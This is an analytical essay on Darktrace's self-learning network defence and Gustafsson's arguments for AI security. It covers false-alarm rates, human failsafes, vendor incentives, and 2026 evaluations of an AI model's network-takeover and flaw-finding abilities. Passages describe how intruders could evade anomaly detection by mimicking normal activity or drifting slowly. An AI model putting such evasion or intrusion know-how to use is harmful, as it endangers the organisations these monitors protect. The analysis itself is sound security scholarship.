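If Horne is right that the main danger is old weaknesses attacked at greater speed, the obvious defence is to fix the weaknesses. Gustafsson instead favoured defensive AI. She argued for it most fully in an interview by Talis Capital (2020), an investment firm that had led a funding round for Darktrace in 2015. She said that attackers change their methods all the time, so trying to know them is "futile", and tools that look for past attacks will miss new ones. Attacks also move "far too quickly for human teams to contain". She concluded that an organisation needs software that learns what is normal for it, notices departures and stops them by itself.

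The argument also covers attacks that don't use AI. One of Gustafsson's examples was WannaCry, ransomware that spread around the world in 2017 by following fixed rules. She said Antigena had defended several NHS trusts against it.

The argument is weakest in claiming that AI is the only defence. Signatures fail against new attacks, but some other defences don't depend on recognising the attack. A patch closes a hole no matter who tries to use it, and a second login check can stop a thief who has the right password. About two months before the WannaCry outbreak, Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw the attack used.

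### How Darktrace's system worked

The software first monitored the traffic on a customer's network, up to 100 million packets (small units of data) per second, according to Ingenia. It used unsupervised machine learning, which works without labelled examples of attacks. It built a pattern of life for each user and device from this traffic. For example, if a payroll clerk's laptop normally connects to the mail server and the payroll system during office hours, it departs from its pattern when it starts contacting dozens of other computers at 3 a.m.

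One odd event may mean little, so the software combined several using Bayesian statistics, a method that starts with an estimate of how likely something is and revises it as evidence comes in. The late hour might raise the estimate slightly, the unfamiliar computers would raise it further, and a large upload further still. The result was a percentage score for how likely the activity was to be a threat.

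Antigena acted once a threat passed a set level of severity. It tried to keep the laptop to its usual activity instead of shutting it down, for instance by cutting the connections to the unfamiliar computers while the clerk's email kept working. It could also temporarily suspend some of a user's privileges or reconfigure part of the network. In 2019 Darktrace added Cyber AI Analyst, which investigated incidents and took over some of the work of interpreting alerts.

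Gustafsson told Safian in 2024 that Darktrace did not need to send its 9,000 customers an update when new ransomware appeared, because the software studied the customer's business and not the attackers. "It will just find it", she said. Detection is not guaranteed, however, because the software finds new ransomware only if the ransomware behaves unusually for that network and its anomaly score rises high enough before the damage is done.

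### New attacks and fast attacks

Gustafsson also told Safian that "the vast majority of these attacks are novel and unpredictable". VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) gives her some support. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, identified 884 flaws that attackers were first seen using in 2025. Attackers had used 28.96% of these flaws on or before the day they were publicly listed, up from 23.6% a year earlier. Even prompt patching may come too late for those. But attackers were first seen using the other 71% after the listing, when defenders could have known about them. The percentages also measure flaws rather than attacks, and a single old flaw can lead to thousands of break-ins.

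Many intrusions don't involve a new flaw. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes a post in which Kevin Beaumont wrote that incidents still begin with "the classics", such as misused passwords and unpatched devices. Attacks that use stolen passwords still support Gustafsson's case, though. A thief who logs in with a real password brings no malicious file for a signature to match, so odd behaviour afterwards may be the only clue. Anomaly detection is therefore useful here even though the attack is not new.

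Her claim about speed has held up better. The language model in Sysdig's ransomware case fixed a failed login in 31 seconds, and no security team can match that pace at every step. But a fast response requires automation, which does not have to use AI. A fixed rule could isolate any computer that contacts 50 others within a minute. AI should do better than fixed rules in less obvious cases, but it is also most likely to make mistakes in those cases.

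Darktrace describes a case involving one of its own customers in Evans's *How Antigena intercepted and delayed a Cobalt Strike intrusion* (2022). The customer had left an internet-facing server unpatched in January 2022, a month after serious flaws in the widely used Log4j software became public. Attackers installed Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for simulating attacks that criminals often misuse. Antigena delayed the attackers, but installing the patch would probably have kept them out.

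### The arithmetic of false alarms

Attacks are so rare compared with ordinary activity that even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. In an example with invented numbers, a company's network produces 10 million events a day, of which 100 are malicious. A detector catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It raises 99 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so an analyst who opens an alarm has about a 1% chance of finding an attack.

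A detector that caught all 100 would add one true alarm. For half the alarms to be true, it would have to flag only about one harmless event in 100,000, a hundredth of the rate in the example. The example's rate is already generous, since the best system in *Hybrid CNN-LSTM Framework for Intelligent Cyber Attack Detection and Prevention* (2026) wrongly flagged about 2% of harmless traffic. On a network with 50,000 connections an hour, that would mean roughly 1,000 false alerts an hour.

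Combining evidence, as Darktrace did, can greatly improve the result. Suppose the detector in the example raises an alarm only when two independent signs both look abnormal, each with the same error rates as before. It then catches about 98 of the 100 malicious events and flags only about 10 harmless ones. In practice the signs are rarely independent, because a software update or an office move can make hundreds of computers behave unusually in several ways at once.

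In their 2010 paper *Outside the Closed World*, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson made the broader criticism that normal traffic varies a great deal, that mistakes have serious consequences, and that knowing something is unusual does not tell an analyst what is wrong. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) still lists these three problems among those any evaluation has to address. A survey of AI tools for sorting alerts, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), concludes that "algorithmic progress has outpaced operational validation".

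A low false-alarm rate can also be misleading by itself. In a small laboratory test reported in *Passive Hybrid Network-Based Intrusion Detection System (Hybrid-NIDS) Combining Suricata and Random Forest* (2026), a signature-based tool caught 61 of 105 attacks and raised 97 false alarms. A machine-learning detector raised no false alarms but caught only one attack, perhaps because its training data differed from the laboratory's traffic. Darktrace's software learned on each customer's own network, which should avoid that problem, so the test is not evidence against it. Still, a buyer needs to know both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, measured on the same traffic, and Gustafsson gave neither when she explained the product to Talis Capital and Safian.

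False alarms matter more when software acts on them. An analyst can dismiss a bad alert, but by then Antigena may have interrupted somebody's work. Darktrace could reduce these interruptions by raising the threshold for action, but Antigena would then stop fewer real attacks.

### Malware that learns to look normal

Heinemeyer's 2018 white paper predicted malware that would learn a network's habits and blend in. This is awkward for Darktrace, because such malware would be the hardest to catch with the method it sold. A program that did only normal things at normal times would never get a high score for unusual behavior.

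Gustafsson came nearest to answering this in 2024. When Safian observed that attackers now had AI too, she said that "the defender has the home turf advantage", since defenders know their own business best. Her argument has considerable merit. Darktrace's software could watch a whole network for months, while an intruder usually starts on one computer and has to explore. That exploration is itself unusual, as is encrypting thousands of files at any time of day.

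She also said that each installation became unique to its customer over time, which would make an attack harder to test in advance. Attackers can keep rebuilding malware until a standard security product stops detecting it, as the Russian group did with its AI agents, but they can't easily do this against software that has learned the normal activity of a network they have not yet entered.

The advantage shrinks when attackers want to do something that employees do anyway. If a salesperson downloads customer records every day, an intruder using that account has only one person's habits to learn. A patient intruder could also change its behaviour slowly enough for software that keeps learning to accept it. Darktrace's founders believed that threats were often already inside networks. Software installed on such a network might learn the intruder's activity as normal, unless it also compared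 each device with similar devices.

### Human control

In 2020 Gustafsson expected that AI would often act "without the human in the loop". In 2023 she told Computer Weekly that there "needs to be a human failsafe mode", so that a person could take control if something went badly wrong. The two statements are compatible, because an AI can act without a human approving each action beforehand and still let one step in afterwards. In the same interview she said that Darktrace's product acted "entirely autonomously", so she evidently saw no contradiction.

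A failsafe works well if the action is mild and easy to undo. When Antigena wrongly cuts a connection, a technician can restore it and the user loses a few minutes, but in a hospital or a power station that delay may be too long. Darktrace let customers take on the risk gradually. According to The Next Web, they could start by turning the AI on only when they were out of the office, then work up to full autonomy. The company also hired a games designer to show on screen what the software was doing and why.

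The argument is in more serious tension with another remark she made in 2023, that people shouldn't hand all their problems to AI "and lose our skills". Three years earlier she had told Talis Capital that Darktrace's AI examined its own findings, so that people no longer had to. Analysts who seldom investigate incidents will be less prepared to take over in an emergency, when the failsafe would depend on them.

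### Darktrace's commercial interest

Darktrace sells AI defences, which is a good reason to check its claims but does not make them false. Safian suggested to Gustafsson that bad news in her industry was good news for Darktrace. She replied that she wanted to avoid "ambulance chasing" and described security as something that lets businesses adopt new technology. Her pitch was gentler than the company's earlier press release about "supercharged" AI attacks.

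Some analysts doubted Darktrace's prospects. In late 2021 the brokerage Peel Hunt wrote, in a report seen by The Stack, that it was "not 100% convinced" that being first to market and selling well would build long-term value. The Stack also cited The Economist's finding that Darktrace had spent 82% of a year's revenue on sales and marketing and 6% on research and development. Because Darktrace spent so much on selling, its rapid growth is weak evidence that its product worked. Joel Stradling of the research firm IDC, quoted by Verdict, thought Darktrace had been very innovative at first but that "the competition has closed the gap". If rivals have matched Darktrace's technology, that is bad for its shareholders but hardly an argument against using AI for defence.

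On 30 January 2023, Quintessential Capital Management, a short-seller that stood to profit if Darktrace's shares fell, published *Autonomy 2.0?*. The report accused Darktrace of exaggerating sales through resellers and presenting one-off hardware sales as recurring software sales, according to Schwartz's *Darktrace—the cybersecurity firm with ties to deceased tech tycoon Mike Lynch* (2024). The shares dropped by as much as 17%, and Gustafsson defended the company against "unfounded inferences".

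Darktrace then hired the accountants EY to review its accounts. UKTN's *Darktrace shares surge as review finds no evidence of fraud* (2023) reported that, according to Darktrace, EY found no evidence of fraud but found a small number of errors in a sample of reseller contracts. Darktrace refused to publish the review, calling it commercially sensitive, but gave copies to two British regulators. Schwartz notes that nobody ever proved wrongdoing. Neither the accusations nor the review tested whether the software caught attackers.

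A clearer example of weak evidence linked to a vendor comes from outside Darktrace. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) claimed that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. Two of its four authors worked for the company Safe Security, and the other two were at the MIT Sloan business school. The paper counted 2,811 attacks and attributed 2,272 of them to eight groups that it said used AI. It included every recorded attack by those groups, so an attack counted as driven by AI even if the group had only once used a chatbot to polish an email.

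The paper also presented WannaCry as an AI-powered attack. Its reference for one of the eight groups was a Darktrace blog post about how Darktrace had stopped it. MIT Sloan removed the paper after Beaumont and others objected, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reported that Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who halted WannaCry's spread, was among those who mocked the paper.

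Vendors do not always exaggerate. Recorded Future (2026), which sells information about cyber threats, concluded that most AI-enabled activity observed in the first half of 2026 added to existing methods rather than replacing them with fully autonomous attacks. This conclusion is somewhat more credible because a more alarming one would probably have been better for the company's business.

### Defence in 2026

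Gustafsson told Talis Capital in 2020 that AI could one day carry out red teaming, or testing an organisation's defences by attacking them. Six years later this is largely possible. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a test of an Anthropic model on a simulated company network. Taking over the network required 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. But the network had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalised for setting off alarms, so the test can't show whether software like Darktrace's would have caught it.

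Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release and in April 2026 began Project Glasswing, which gave the model to about 50 partners so they could find flaws in important software before attackers did. This work is related to red teaming, but much of it was searching code for flaws rather than attacking a company's live network. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, on tests that mostly measured how well models exploit known flaws.

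Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 notable organisations disclosed serious flaws at a rate 262% above their 2025 baseline. But Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and Epoch AI thought earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with similar spending. Mythos Preview found just one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily checked open-source project.

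Fixing the flaws has been much slower than finding them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had separately reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Many of those reports were recent, but some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

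Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reported that only 202 of 26,153 findings were listed as fixed as the project approached five months. That is less than 1%, but most of the findings had not yet reached a maintainer. About 8% of those that had were fixed. Garrity also noted that Anthropic's dashboard showed a higher total of 421 patches. Among findings rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical in severity, compared with only 51.3% for the maintainers.

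It is hard to tell how much harm all this has prevented, because the number of flaws found is a poor measure of the number of attacks prevented. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counted 1,061 flaws found with AI's help. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same as the rate for all flaws. Patches may have arrived in time, or attackers may never have bothered with most of these flaws anyway.

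No study seems to compare AI detection, AI flaw-finding and ordinary patching by the harm they prevent in similar organisations. What is known about attacks suggests that an organisation that neglects patches and login checks would probably gain most from fixing that first, because finding a flaw protects nobody until somebody writes a patch and customers install it. An organisation that already does both would probably gain more from detection, which can catch intruders who use stolen passwords or brand-new exploits. After testing Mythos Preview, both the AI Security Institute and Anthropic recommended regular updates, access controls and logging.

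AI may still prove essential for some of this ordinary work. Epoch AI expects that wide access to models like Mythos would force organisations to patch much faster, and people are already struggling to keep up. Anthropic says that businesses used another of its models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code. Anthropic sells that service, so it has the same sort of interest that Darktrace had. Gustafsson was moving towards prevention herself by 2024. She told Safian that Darktrace had started by sounding alarms, then began stopping attacks, and was now looking for each customer's weak points to strengthen them before anyone attacked.
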